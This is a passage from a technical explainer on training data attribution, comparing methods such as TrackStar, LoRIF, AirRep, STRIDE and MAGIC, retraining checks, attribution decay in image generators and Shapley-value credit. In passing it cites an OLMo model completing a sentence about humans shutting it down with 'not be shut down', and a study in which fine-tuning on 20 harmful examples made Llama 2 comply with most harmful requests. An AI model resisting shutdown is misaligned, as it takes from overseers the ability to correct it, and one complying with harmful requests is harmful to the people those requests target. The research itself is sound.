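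BM25 was clearly better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the fact. A language model judged whether they did, and roughly one in eight of its judgments was wrong, which is too few to explain BM25's lead. But TrackStar's passages changed the traced model's answer about 2.5 times as much as BM25's did.

The last column gives the results of a tail-patch test. The researchers take the finished model, train it for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measure the change in the probability of the correct answer. They do this separately for each of the top ten passages and average the results over all the facts.

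The test therefore measures how training a finished model on a passage once more changes it, not what the passage contributed when the model first learned the fact. A passage from which the model learned the fact early in training may have little effect when the model is trained on it again.

A smaller test, with Wikipedia sentences as the candidates, suggests that this matters. For facts the model got right, training on a sentence known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.32 points, compared with 0.69 for TrackStar's choices. For facts it got wrong, the figures were 1.10 and 1.42. TrackStar's proportional advantage over sentences that state the fact was thus much smaller when the model still had something to learn. In both cases, TrackStar's choices raised the probability more than twice as much as BM25's did.

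One would also expect TrackStar to do well on this test because it ranks passages by their gradients, and a training step moves the weights along a passage's gradient. This similarity can't be the whole explanation, because the version without scaling or curvature correction also used gradients and raised the probability by only 0.04 points.

Chang and colleagues also trained models with 154 million and 1 billion weights. TrackStar ranked supporting passages higher as models grew and as they trained for longer, so the gap between support and influence narrowed. The researchers suggest that more capable models rely more on text that states a fact. But even in the largest model, the sentences that stated a fact changed the answer less than the ones TrackStar chose.

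### What the influential passages contain

For facts that appeared in roughly 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40% of the ten passages TrackStar ranked highest stated the fact, and another 40% contained at least part of one of the names in it. Asked which city Alemayehu Shumye died in, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa. TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California who writes about Ethiopian politics. The model may have guessed the city from the first name.

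For the question of whom Disneyland is named after, the top passage explained that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. That passage could have taught the model that places often share a name with a person. For the question of which city Cadillac was founded in, the top passage was about a gaming podcast. This result is harder to explain, and the researchers regard it as noise.

TrackStar can also help investigate wrong answers. The model got 1,592 of the facts wrong, and for 28.5% of these the researchers found at least one highly ranked passage that supported the model's answer. Many of these answers turned out to be correct. For example, the model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom and the answer key said Australia, but both countries have a park by that name. More often, the passages only partly matched the question, which suggests that the model was guessing.

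### Paying once and paying per question

If each number takes up four bytes, the compressed gradients need

$$365{,}000{,}000\times 65{,}536\times 4\ \text{bytes}\approx 96\ \text{trillion bytes},$$

or 96 TB. This agrees with the 87 TB that Chang and colleagues report if they counted 1,024 bytes to the kilobyte. It comes to about 600 bytes per token, compared with about 8 for the index that OLMoTrace searches. Without compression, each gradient would take up 32 GB and the whole collection nearly 12 million TB. Results for the 8-billion-weight model were still improving at 65,536 numbers per passage, but the researchers stopped there because of memory limits.

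The index has to be built only once for each version of the model, because it is valid for only one set of weights. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, estimate that computing a gradient for every passage often costs more than $1 million for a large language model.

Answering each question then requires computing one more gradient and comparing it with everything in the index. The arithmetic is simple, but the computer has to read all the saved gradients. Reading 96 TB from disks that deliver 5 GB per second would take more than five hours. Many questions can share one reading, so the time per question depends heavily on how many are processed together.

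### Smaller gradients: LoGra and LoRIF

TrackStar compresses gradients in a way equivalent to LoGra, a method developed by Choe and colleagues. The main advantage is that the program never has to build the full gradient. For each token, it compresses a layer's inputs and the slopes at its outputs before multiplying them. For a model with 8 billion weights and gradients compressed to about 4,000 numbers, the random matrices take up about 1 GB, whereas compressing the full gradient directly would require a 128 TB matrix.

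The researchers tested LoGra on Llama 3 8B with 1 billion tokens of web text. At the speed they report, indexing would take about 59 hours on one A100 graphics processor. The saved gradients took up 3.5 TB. EK-FAC, which doesn't save the training gradients, needs only 89 GB, but answering 256 questions with it would take 11,300 processor-hours. LoGra's measured speed at this step was almost 6,500 times higher, so it would need less than two processor-hours.

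LoGra takes up disk space and loses some accuracy. In tests that retrained small models, it did slightly worse than EK-FAC and better than the other methods. The test on Llama 3 also covers very little of that model's training data, which contained 15 trillion tokens. Choe and colleagues only suppose that most of their sample was in that data.

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, January 2026) compresses the saved gradients further. After LoGra's projection, the gradient for each layer is a small matrix. LoRIF replaces it with one column and one row whose product is as close to the matrix as possible. For a 64-by-64 matrix, it stores 128 numbers instead of 4,096. LoRIF also keeps only the most important directions of the curvature matrix, which would otherwise become too large for memory.

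The approximation is crude. In the OLMo model that the researchers tested, the column and row captured only about 31% to 39% of the matrix, measured by the sum of its squared entries. But the savings make it possible to start with a much larger matrix, and rough copies of large matrices worked better than exact copies of small ones:

| Model and method | Saved gradients | Time for 1,000 questions | Tail-patch score | Indexing time |
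|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, LoGra | 1,639 GiB | 782 seconds | 0.55 | 68 hours |
| OLMo 3 7B, LoRIF (small) | 81 GiB | 36 seconds | 0.50 | 68 hours |
| OLMo 3 7B, LoRIF (large) | 647 GiB | 470 seconds | 0.99 | 72 hours |
| Apertus 70B, LoGra | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 seconds | 0.18 | 180 hours |
| Apertus 70B, LoRIF (small) | 334 GiB | 223 seconds | 0.26 | 186 hours |
| Apertus 70B, LoRIF (large) | 1,335 GiB | 844 seconds | 0.39 | 200 hours |

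The advertised 20-fold reduction in storage is for OLMo, and it came with a slightly lower score. For the model with 70 billion weights, the reduction was about fivefold, with a higher score. The tail-patch scores can't be compared with TrackStar's because Li and colleagues trained on several passages at once and used different settings.

Indexing took slightly longer with LoRIF than with LoGra in most of these tests. EK-FAC was more accurate than both on GPT-2, a small model that the researchers could retrain. Its linear datamodeling score was 0.39, compared with 0.34 for the best version of LoRIF and 0.31 for LoGra. But EK-FAC took 20 hours to answer 487 questions, while LoRIF took less than five minutes.

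The two large tests used 2.2 million and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, truncated to 1,024 and 512 tokens respectively. The researchers didn't try to trace anything back to pretraining.

### Learned shortcuts: AirRep and STRIDE

*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced AirRep, which scores training examples without computing gradients. It uses a small text model with 30 million weights to turn each training example and each question into 384 numbers. Ordinary search models also turn text into numbers, but they learn to match texts with similar meanings, while AirRep learns from how training on different examples affected a language model.

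To produce this training data, the researchers fine-tuned a 500-million-weight model 10,000 times, on 1,000 examples each time, and recorded its loss on test questions. AirRep then learned to predict which of two sets of examples would lead to a lower loss. It also counts the most relevant examples in a set more heavily instead of just adding up their effects.

On four fine-tuning datasets, AirRep had an average linear datamodeling score of 0.26. The best version of LoGra scored 0.18 and needed 48 times as much storage. AirRep also processed examples about 80 times as fast. At four bytes per number, an AirRep index of C4 would take up about 0.6 TB, compared with 96 TB for TrackStar's. But developers must first do the 10,000 small training runs. Because AirRep uses only the text, it gives the same ranking for every model unless someone retrains it.

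*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, June 2026) instead assigns the training examples to as many as 1,000 random, overlapping groups. For each group, it trains a small add-on that adjusts the model's output to favour that group's text while leaving the model's other predictions mostly unchanged. To trace an answer, it switches on each add-on in turn and records how the loss on the answer changes. It then uses LASSO to find a small set of examples that could explain all the changes, much as *ContextCite* does with sentences in a model's input.

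The largest case had 11.4 million examples and 1,000 measurements, so the calculation works only if very few examples matter. Dagli and colleagues assume that about 50 do. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2023 study, in which the top 100,000 or so passages accounted for at most about half of the positive influence. If influence is that spread out, a list of 50 examples will miss most of it.

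The researchers tested STRIDE on the pretraining data of four small models, the largest with 1.38 billion weights. Tracing 500 answers from that model took 9.9 hours. The researchers estimate that LoGra would have taken 52 hours and AirRep 116, but they ran neither to completion. The advertised 12-fold speedup is relative to AirRep, the most accurate of the other methods.

STRIDE had the highest linear datamodeling scores in this test, but they were only 0.16 to 0.18. Extra training on its top-ranked examples had hardly more effect than extra training on random ones, and sometimes less. Dagli and colleagues describe the method as grounded in retraining, but its add-ons only imitate the effects of retraining and are trained without any retrained models. In one of their examples, OLMo 2 7B completed a sentence about humans trying to shut it down with "not be shut down". The text STRIDE ranked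 as most influential was advice for federal contractors on a government shutdown.

A method that doesn't examine the model can fail to distinguish text that affected the model from text that merely matches the question. In a test with leaked exam questions, Dagli and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on web text mixed with copies of maths problems, then asked it those problems. AirRep found the leaked copy for 90% of the problems the model had memorized and 94% of those it hadn't, so it was evidently detecting identical text. LoGra placed 62% of the copies among its 100 highest or 100 lowest scores, and STRIDE placed 33% there.

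### The size of a full corpus

OLMo 2 32B was trained on 3.2 billion documents. TrackStar's 365 million passages are about a ninth as many, though they made up its model's entire training corpus. STRIDE's 11.4 million examples equal about 0.4% of OLMo 2's document count, and LoRIF's 3.8 million about 0.1%. The largest dataset in AirRep's tests had about 250,000 examples, less than 0.01%. LoGra's billion tokens are about 0.02% of OLMo 2's 4.6 trillion.

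As a rough estimate, indexing a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens at LoGra's published speed for a model with 8 billion weights would take about 272,000 processor-hours. Choe and colleagues give a price of about $4 an hour, so this would cost about $1.1 million. Storing 65,536 numbers for each of the corpus's 3.2 billion documents would take about 840 TB, which would cost about $220,000 a year at their price of $0.03 per terabyte-hour.

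A company that trains such models could afford this, but a larger model would need more computation for every gradient. The company would also have to repeat the indexing whenever it changed the weights.

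## Checking influence scores by retraining the model

Influence scores are useful for tracing only if the top-ranked passages affected the model. Retraining without each passage is impractical, but researchers can retrain once without all the text that teaches a particular thing, then check whether influence functions give that text high scores. Sindlinger and colleagues did this in November 2026 with models trained from scratch.

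### Removing everything that teaches one thing

The researchers studied four grammatical patterns, including reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself." They used a program that analyses grammar to find the training sentences containing the pattern. They trained one model on all the text and another on the text without those sentences, then gave both models pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself." A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

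If the full model passes and the filtered one fails, the removed sentences are presumably the reason. The researchers used only pairs with this result for the last step. They scored a sample of about 5 million training sentences and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern. Each score was the sentence's influence on the correct version minus its influence on the incorrect one. Subtracting should cancel out the effect of text that makes both versions more likely, such as other sentences about boys getting hurt.

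| Pattern | Correct and incorrect example | Filtered model (largest datasets) | Top ten with the pattern, best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with words for quantity | There are few cars / There are all cars | Better than guessing | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | No better than guessing | At most 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | About the same as guessing | At most 51% | Lower |
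| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | No better than guessing | 30% | 100% |

The 86% comes from the one pattern that the filtered models could still handle, so it is less impressive than it looks. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some sentences with that pattern. Removal worked much better for words that need a negative, cutting accuracy from 86% to 54%.

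BM25 probably gets a perfect score on reflexives because the two sentences differ in one word. After the subtraction, BM25 is just searching for "himself", and sentences with that word usually contain the pattern.

Many of the sentences that counted as misses were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it matches a male pronoun to a boy, so sentences like it may well help a model learn the pattern. But they weren't enough on their own, because the filtered model was trained on them too and still failed.

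### Why facts were harder

For facts, the filter removed sentences linking two names, such as Paris and France. To pass the test, a model had to rank the correct answer first in all three wordings, from a list averaging about 32 candidates. The test covered only facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times in the training text.

Removing the supporting text lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points, from 18.8%, for a model trained on a general collection of text, and by 3.2 points, from 20.5%, for a model trained on Wikipedia. These small net drops combine larger losses and gains. The full Wikipedia model got about 660 of the 3,221 facts right, and the filtered model got 261 of those wrong. Since the net drop was only about 100 facts, the filtered model must also have got about 160 facts right that the full model got wrong.

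Less competition from other answers may explain some of the gains, as with Warsaw and Prague. But the two models were also trained on their data in different orders, so some of the gains may be due to chance. If so, some of the 261 losses may be too, and the test would require influence functions to find text that hadn't mattered.

For the general collection, at most 35% of the best influence method's top ten results were sentences naming both halves of the fact. For Wikipedia, the figure was at most 26%. The researchers also classified the top Wikipedia results of one method, K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction. Of these, 66% named only one half of the fact and 19% named both. About 22% had no proper verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers blame scaling every gradient to length 1, which gives a name more weight in a very short sentence.

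The method probably did better than the 26% suggests. For less common names, the filter had also removed sentences that mentioned only one half of the fact, but those sentences counted as misses. Removing some of the 66% may therefore have made the model lose the fact.

BM25 did worse than the best influence method on facts, the opposite of what Chang and colleagues found with TrackStar. This is largely because of the subtraction. Subtracting BM25's score for "Paris is in Germany" from its score for "Paris is in France" leaves only the difference between "France" and "Germany", so any sentence about France can score highly. BM25 improved substantially when the researchers ranked by the correct sentence alone. That setting is also more realistic, because someone tracing an answer doesn't usually have a matching wrong answer to subtract. Influence functions gave similar rankings either way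 for facts, "there" sentences and questions, but needed the subtraction for reflexives and words that require a negative.

K-FAC was the most consistent method overall, TrackStar was slightly better on facts, and a method that ignores curvature was usually the worst. All the models were GPT-2-type models, and the largest dataset had 5.6 billion tokens, about 0.1% of what OLMo 2 32B was trained on. The researchers trained each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much of the difference between a full and a filtered model was due to chance.

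### Two runs on the same data

Retraining is itself a noisy check because results vary by chance between runs. Suppose that including a travel guide in the training data raises the model's probability of "Warsaw" by 0.02 on average, but that this probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.04. The difference would reach twice its standard error after about 32 runs with the guide and 32 without it. A document with a tenth of that effect would require 100 times as many runs.

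Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore treat training as a draw from a distribution of possible models. They define a training example's influence as the difference between the distributions with and without it. That difference can be a shift in the average, which the linear datamodeling score measures, or a change in the spread. In one experiment, where networks fitted a curve to a set of points, removing one point changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. A method that compared only averages would have ranked that point too low.

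They argue that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". An influence function can predict the change in the distribution well and still correlate poorly with a single retrained model. Their explanation differs from that of Bae and colleagues, who showed that the formula estimates something other than the effect of leave-one-out retraining, but both explanations may be right. Their defence is slightly uncomfortable because more noise means that more runs are needed to find out whether the method works.

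Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give a new reason to expect influence functions to work. One can calculate how a slightly larger weight on one example would have changed the final model by following the training run step by step. They prove that this calculation approaches the influence function if training settles into a minimum and a few other conditions hold, except for a component in directions where the loss is flat. Unlike Koh and Liang's argument, the proof doesn't require a single minimum. On a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the step-by-step calculation and the influence function eventually reached a correlation of about 0.9. Training of large language models usually stops before it settles into a minimum, so the proof doesn't directly cover them.

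Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, average over many models without training each from scratch. The program starts at the finished weights and takes thousands of small steps. Each step follows the training gradient, adds random noise and pulls the weights back towards where they started. Along the way, the program records the loss on every training example and on the query. The score is the negative of their covariance:

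$$\mathcal I(z,q)=-\operatorname{Cov}\big(L(z,\theta),\,L(q,\theta)\big)$$

If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, more training on the example should also lower the loss on the query. The method doesn't compute a Hessian, so the Hessian doesn't need to have an inverse. In the earlier example with the numbers 1, 2 and 6 and a query at 5, the covariance for the 6 is about 2.06 if nothing pulls the weights back, so the method predicts that removing the 6 raises the query's loss by that amount. The influence function predicted 2, and the true increase was a little over 4, so averaging barely helps with an example this influential.

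In retraining tests on small photos, the Bayesian method was about as accurate as EK-FAC and took about five times as long. On a language model with 14 million weights, it was less accurate than EK-FAC, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling the weights well. For the largest language models they tried, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC, but that comparison covered only 400 training passages and 18 queries, and they didn't retrain those models to check the scores. The method also samples only models close to the finished one, while retraining from different starting weights could produce a model far from it.

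### Going back through the training run

Another way to deal with chance is to fix every random choice in training, as Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) do in *MAGIC*. They ask how a particular model would have turned out with different data, and use REPLAY, the algorithm that works backward through training, to compute each example's exact influence.

A two-step training run shows how this works. The model is again a single number $\theta$ with a loss of $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$. It starts at 0 and moves halfway to the target at each step. The first step, on the number 6, takes it to 3, and the second, on the number 2, takes it to 2.5. For a query at 5, the final loss is 3.125 and its slope is −2.5.

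Going backward, the program first passes the last step, which halves the effect of anything before it, so the slope becomes −1.25. At the first step, the 6 moved the model by 3, so its score is 3 × (−1.25) = −3.75. The method predicts that skipping the 6 would raise the loss by 3.75. Without that step the model would have ended at 1, with a loss of 8, so the true increase is 4.875. The score is an exact derivative, but it underestimates the increase because the loss doesn't change linearly as the step is removed.

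A real run has thousands of steps, and saving the model after each one would take too much space. REPLAY saves only a few copies and repeats training steps from a saved copy when it needs the model at another step, as *GUILD* (2026) explains. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduced the algorithm and reports that it can handle models with billions of weights.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random sets of 1% of the training data and retraining. The results were by far the best reported in such tests. On an image classifier, MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, it scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes. Its accuracy declined when the researchers removed as much as 20% of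 the data.

The Gemma test covered only fine-tuning, which changed only a small set of added weights. Training also has to be smooth, so that slightly changing how much an example counts in training does not change the output erratically. One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and start tracing from there, but this leaves out the influence of the data used in those steps.

MAGIC needs three to five times as much compute for each query as for training the model. A single query on the image classifier took 15 minutes on one A100 processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But their compute stays roughly constant as queries are added, while MAGIC's grows in proportion, so tracing 1,000 answers with MAGIC would take as much compute as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces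 this by sending a weighted mixture of queries through each backward pass, then estimating every query's scores from fewer passes. The largest language model in the paper had 92 million weights.

Long training runs are another problem. *MathaMAGICal* applied MAGIC to small language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. In a run of 30,518 steps, a quantity that the program carries backward through training grew by about 0.4% to 0.5% per step, and 44.7% of the influence scores became too large to represent. Limiting the quantity's size gave finite influence scores, but their linear datamodeling scores were only 0.17 and 0.22, close to chance. Over windows of 100 steps in a larger model, the linear datamodeling scores were 0.86 to 0.99.

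Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found a similar pattern in methods that also follow the training run but need less computation. Errors grew with the size of each training step and the number of steps remaining. Much of the error arose because the formulas assumed a simpler training procedure than AdamW, which most developers use. Correcting this raised the correlation with retraining from 0.43 to 0.83 in one test on GPT-2. On a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the corrected correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.67, depending on the step size.

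Fixing the random choices also means that a ranking of individual blocks of text may hold only for that training run. *MathaMAGICal* reports that changing the random seed, the batch size or the training procedure produced a new ranking of the same blocks that had almost no correlation with the old one (−0.01 to 0.09). Patterns across types of text did carry over. For example, worked solutions were always overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. After all the worked solutions were removed, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after the same amount of random text was removed. So MAGIC may correctly identify what affected a particular model, but a developer who wants to improve the next one would learn more from the types of text than from the individual blocks.

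### When a simple comparison does better

In 2024, Li and colleagues tested whether influence functions work on language models, using a case where the cause of the model's behavior was fairly clear. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones. The model then complied with about 90% of harmful requests, compared with less than 1% after training on harmless examples alone, so the harmful examples as a group had caused the change.

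Three influence methods ranked the training examples for each harmful reply. They put a harmful example first in 0.1% to 7.3% of cases, while a random choice would have been harmful 8% of the time. For a reply about insider trading, one method's top result was advice on recycling paper. A much simpler method, which compares the model's internal vectors for the reply and each training example, put a harmful example first in 97.7% of cases.

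That is a bad result for influence functions, but the test suits the simpler method, which, like the Vector Filter, works best when the cause resembles the effect. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts and then asked about them in wordings that appeared nowhere in the training documents. Comparing internal vectors did poorly throughout. Most influence methods also did poorly, especially when many documents stated the same fact. BM25 did well because each invented fact had distinctive words.

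Yu and colleagues traced part of the failure to the usual training loss. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct word, then

$$\nabla\big(-\log p\big)=(1-p)\,\nabla\Big(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big).$$

When the model is 99% sure of a word, the factor $1-p$ shrinks that word's gradient to a hundredth, so words that state a well-learned fact contribute almost nothing to the document's score. Yu and colleagues dropped the factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. Together, these changes raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. Dropping the factor also improved results by up to 4.9 times in a retraining test on real facts. Some of the reported failures may therefore come from how researchers compute the scores rather than from the idea of influence.

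*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared influence methods with simple baselines on three practical tasks: choosing training data, finding toxic examples and tracing facts. No method was best at all three, and ordinary classifiers sometimes matched or beat attribution methods at finding toxic text. A harder version of the toxicity task added polite refusals of toxic requests to the training data. These refusals cover the same subjects as the toxic examples but teach the opposite behaviour, so a method that measures effects should tell them apart. The attribution methods did substantially worse on this version, which suggests that they had partly been detecting the subject.

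### Changing the weight or changing the text

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used four models with 1 to 7 billion weights to test whether influence scores predict the effect of changing how much an example counts. They used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that most increased or decreased a model's tendency to admit that it couldn't answer a question. They then counted the selected examples twice or deleted them, and trained again with the data in the same order. Each change affected 2.5% of the examples.

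The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Selecting examples by influence was not reliably better than selecting them at random. Making the changes stronger or weaker didn't produce a clear pattern either.

The researchers then kept the selected questions but rewrote the answers. Rewriting them to say that the model couldn't answer made the trained model give such responses much more often, and rewriting them as direct answers had the opposite effect. Rewriting the selected examples worked considerably better than rewriting random ones, so the scores were useful for choosing which examples to change.

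The effect of rewriting an answer isn't quite what influence scores are supposed to measure. Rewriting puts new information into the training data, so its effect is weak evidence of what the old answer had contributed. One of the selected questions asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and a question like that is useful for teaching a model to admit ignorance, whatever the old answer was. The rewriting result may be enough for someone who wants to change a model, but the failure of deletion is more relevant for someone who wants to know why the model behaves as it does.

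### Do the methods agree?

When retraining takes too much compute, comparing one method with another may not be a reliable substitute. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal vectors, separate text-embedding models or shared words. Rankings agreed moderately between methods that used the same kind of information. Agreement between methods that used different kinds was low and depended on the task, though it changed little from one model to another.

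Methods with low overall agreement can still do equally well in practice. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that such methods often agree on which of two documents matters more, even when their full rankings differ. That may be enough for choosing training data, but it is less reassuring for tracing, which usually aims to identify the few documents behind an answer. Agreement between two gradient methods isn't strong confirmation, because both can make the same mistake.

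## Sources whose removal changes nothing, and models built to measure it

If a model would have given the same answer without a particular training document, even a perfect attribution method would give that document a score of zero. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, found that many AI-generated images have no single source whose removal changes them much.

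### An image generator with removable parts

Dai and Gifford, at MIT, studied diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove some of it at each step until an image appears. They trained an ensemble of separate models, each on a different selection of the data, and averaged the models' predictions at every step. They could then see what the ensemble would have produced without a given training image by switching off every model trained on it and running the others from the same starting noise, with no retraining.

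The selections have to overlap so that any one image can be removed without losing any other. Suppose there are four models and each image goes to two of them. There are six ways to choose two models from four, so six images can each have their own pair. Removing the image that went to models 1 and 2 leaves models 3 and 4, and every other image went to at least one of those. The number of images that can be handled this way grows quickly with the number of models. With 20 models and ten for each image, it is 184,756.

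In MIT's *When AI art has no author*, Gifford calls this the first exact method for deleting training data on a large scale. It is exact because the remaining models never trained on the deleted image. But switching off models 1 and 2 also changes how much the other images influence the output, since an image that went to models 3 and 4 now affects every remaining model. The output may therefore differ from that of an ensemble retrained without the deleted image.

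### Attribution decay

The researchers trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images each. The images came from seven public collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photos), CelebA (celebrities), MetFaces (faces in artworks) and ArtBench (art). They also trained 24 conventional diffusion models on the same data. The two kinds of model rarely differed by much more than a factor of two on a standard measure of image quality. The ensembles did relatively badly with little data, often producing blurry images, but did better with more.

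For each generated image, the researchers removed one source at a time and recorded the largest change any removal caused. In 16 of the ensembles a source was a single image, in six it was all the photos of one person, and in two it was all the works of one artist. The largest change shrank as the training set grew, which the researchers call attribution decay. They found it for all three kinds of source, whether they measured change by comparing pixels or with software that compares what pictures show.

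An ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks generated an image that most resembled *Man in Prayer*, which dates from the 1400s and may be the work of Robert Campin. Removing Campin's works from the training data clearly changed the image. Another ensemble, trained on 50,000 artworks, generated an image that most resembled a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's works barely changed it. In the second case, the closest match had little effect on the output, and the same can be true of the matching text that OLMoTrace finds.

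Attribution decay could have been a side effect of the ensemble design, because models trained on more data may agree more, so switching some off matters less. To check this, Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 conventional models on sets of 256 or 1,024 handwritten digits, nearly all of them with one image left out. Leaving out an image again had a smaller effect in the larger set. To test whether this was just because each image is a smaller share of a larger dataset, they also split the digits into 96 random groups and removed one group at a time. The effect still shrank as the dataset grew.

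The word "unattributable" in the paper's title is a little strong. Of 3,731 black-and-white digits from one ensemble, only 14 stayed exactly the same whichever training image the researchers removed. Elsewhere they measured how small the changes were, without setting a cutoff below which an image counts as unattributable. The largest training set was thousands of times smaller than those of some commercial generators, which use up to about a billion images. Dai and Gifford expect such generators to show more decay, but note that about one in a million images from these models is still a near-copy of a training image.

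### What carries over to text

All of this evidence comes from image models. Dai and Gifford suspect that the cause is redundancy, with many training images containing the same useful features. If so, language models should show attribution decay too, because redundancy is a property of the data. The decay may be even clearer in text, because a pixel can change slightly, while a model that always chooses its most probable word will keep answering "Warsaw" until another word becomes more probable.

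Testing this directly takes many training runs. Li and colleagues, who developed LoRIF, measured the effect of removing each of 50 examples from a set of only 1,024 text sequences. They repeated the experiment 50 times to average out random variation, which took 2,550 training runs in total.

The closest evidence from text comes from removing many passages at once. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected 50-token sequences whose second half a model could reproduce from the first. They deleted every exact copy from the training text and trained a new model, which could still complete up to 40% of the sequences. They found near-duplicates in the training data for every one of these that they looked up. When they deleted every passage that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a sequence,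 a new model could still complete about 1%, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) reports retraining a model after removing all the documents relevant to a sample of trivia questions. Accuracy fell substantially on questions that originally had many relevant documents, so those documents mattered as a group. On questions with few relevant documents, the model did badly both before and after the removal. Removing a document can therefore change nothing either because many others state the same fact or because the model never learned it.

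Redundancy also makes influence harder to estimate. When Yu and colleagues increased the number of training documents that stated each of their invented facts from 1 to 50, the share of the correct documents that TRAK found fell from about 90% to less than 10%, and the share that EK-FAC found fell from 70% to 45%.

A language model can have removable parts too. *FlexOlmo* (2025) combines components trained separately on different datasets, and users can leave out a component, along with its data, without retraining. It was designed to let data owners opt out, but comparing answers with and without a component could also show what its dataset contributed. This comparison can't isolate the effect of a single document, and a fact may remain in another component after one is removed.

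### One fact in 1,000 documents

Suppose 1,000 training documents state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and that a model trained on $m$ of them gives the correct answer with probability

$$p(m)=\frac{m}{m+10}.$$

This formula is invented, but it has a realistic shape in that the first few documents help a lot and later ones add little.

| Documents removed | Probability of "Warsaw" | Fall in probability |
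|---|---|---|
| None | 0.990 | – |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.00001 |
| 500 | 0.980 | 0.01 |
| 990 | 0.500 | 0.49 |
| All 1,000 | 0 | 0.99 |

Each document has a leave-one-out effect of about 0.00001, and the 1,000 effects add up to 0.01, about 1% of what the documents contribute together. The usual retraining tests wouldn't reveal this gap, because a random half of the training data would still contain about 500 of the documents.

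Removing documents in groups gives a better answer only if each group includes nearly every statement of the fact. If one publisher wrote 300 of the documents, removing its whole collection lowers the probability by just 0.004. Finding all the statements is difficult when they use different words, and even with the right groups, retraining for each one takes a lot of compute. For image generators, *GUDA* estimates the effect of removing a group by briefly training the finished model to unlearn it.

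### Sharing the credit

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the whole effect among the sources. A document's Shapley value is the average increase in probability from adding it to the training data, taken over all possible orders of adding the 1,000 documents. In any order, the first document raises the probability from 0 to 0.09, while the last adds only 0.00001. Because the documents are interchangeable here, each gets 0.99/1,000, or about 0.001, which is 100 times its leave-one-out effect.

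*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves the same result for a simpler case where one document is enough to teach the fact. Each document's leave-one-out effect is then exactly zero, and its Shapley value is the value of the fact divided by the number of documents.

According to *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024), researchers usually justify the Shapley value as the only rule that meets four conditions:

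- A source that never adds anything gets nothing.
- Sources that always add the same amount get equal credit.
- The shares add up to the total.
- A source's shares for separate outputs can be added together.

The third condition makes Shapley values attractive for payments. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) proposes using them to divide royalties, because two copyright owners with nearly identical data would both have leave-one-out effects close to zero. But calculating Shapley values exactly would require training a separate model on every possible combination of sources, which means more than a million models for 20 publishers.

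Equal credit can also be unfair. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) points out that someone who copies a dataset gets as much credit as the people who created it. In the example with 1,000 documents, if one is the original and the other 999 are copies, the original author gets 0.1% of the credit. The paper proposes a version of Data Shapley that credits creators for the original and later contributors only for what they add. This requires knowing who copied whom, which may not be clear from the text alone.

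### Is a source with no effect responsible?

Dai and Gifford treat an output as attributable to a source only if removing that source would change the output. They suggest that a company sued for copyright infringement might argue that its model hadn't drawn on a particular work because removing the work doesn't change the output. If that argument succeeded, using more works would make companies safer. Dai calls it ironic that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is" (Yavuz, 2026, *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*).

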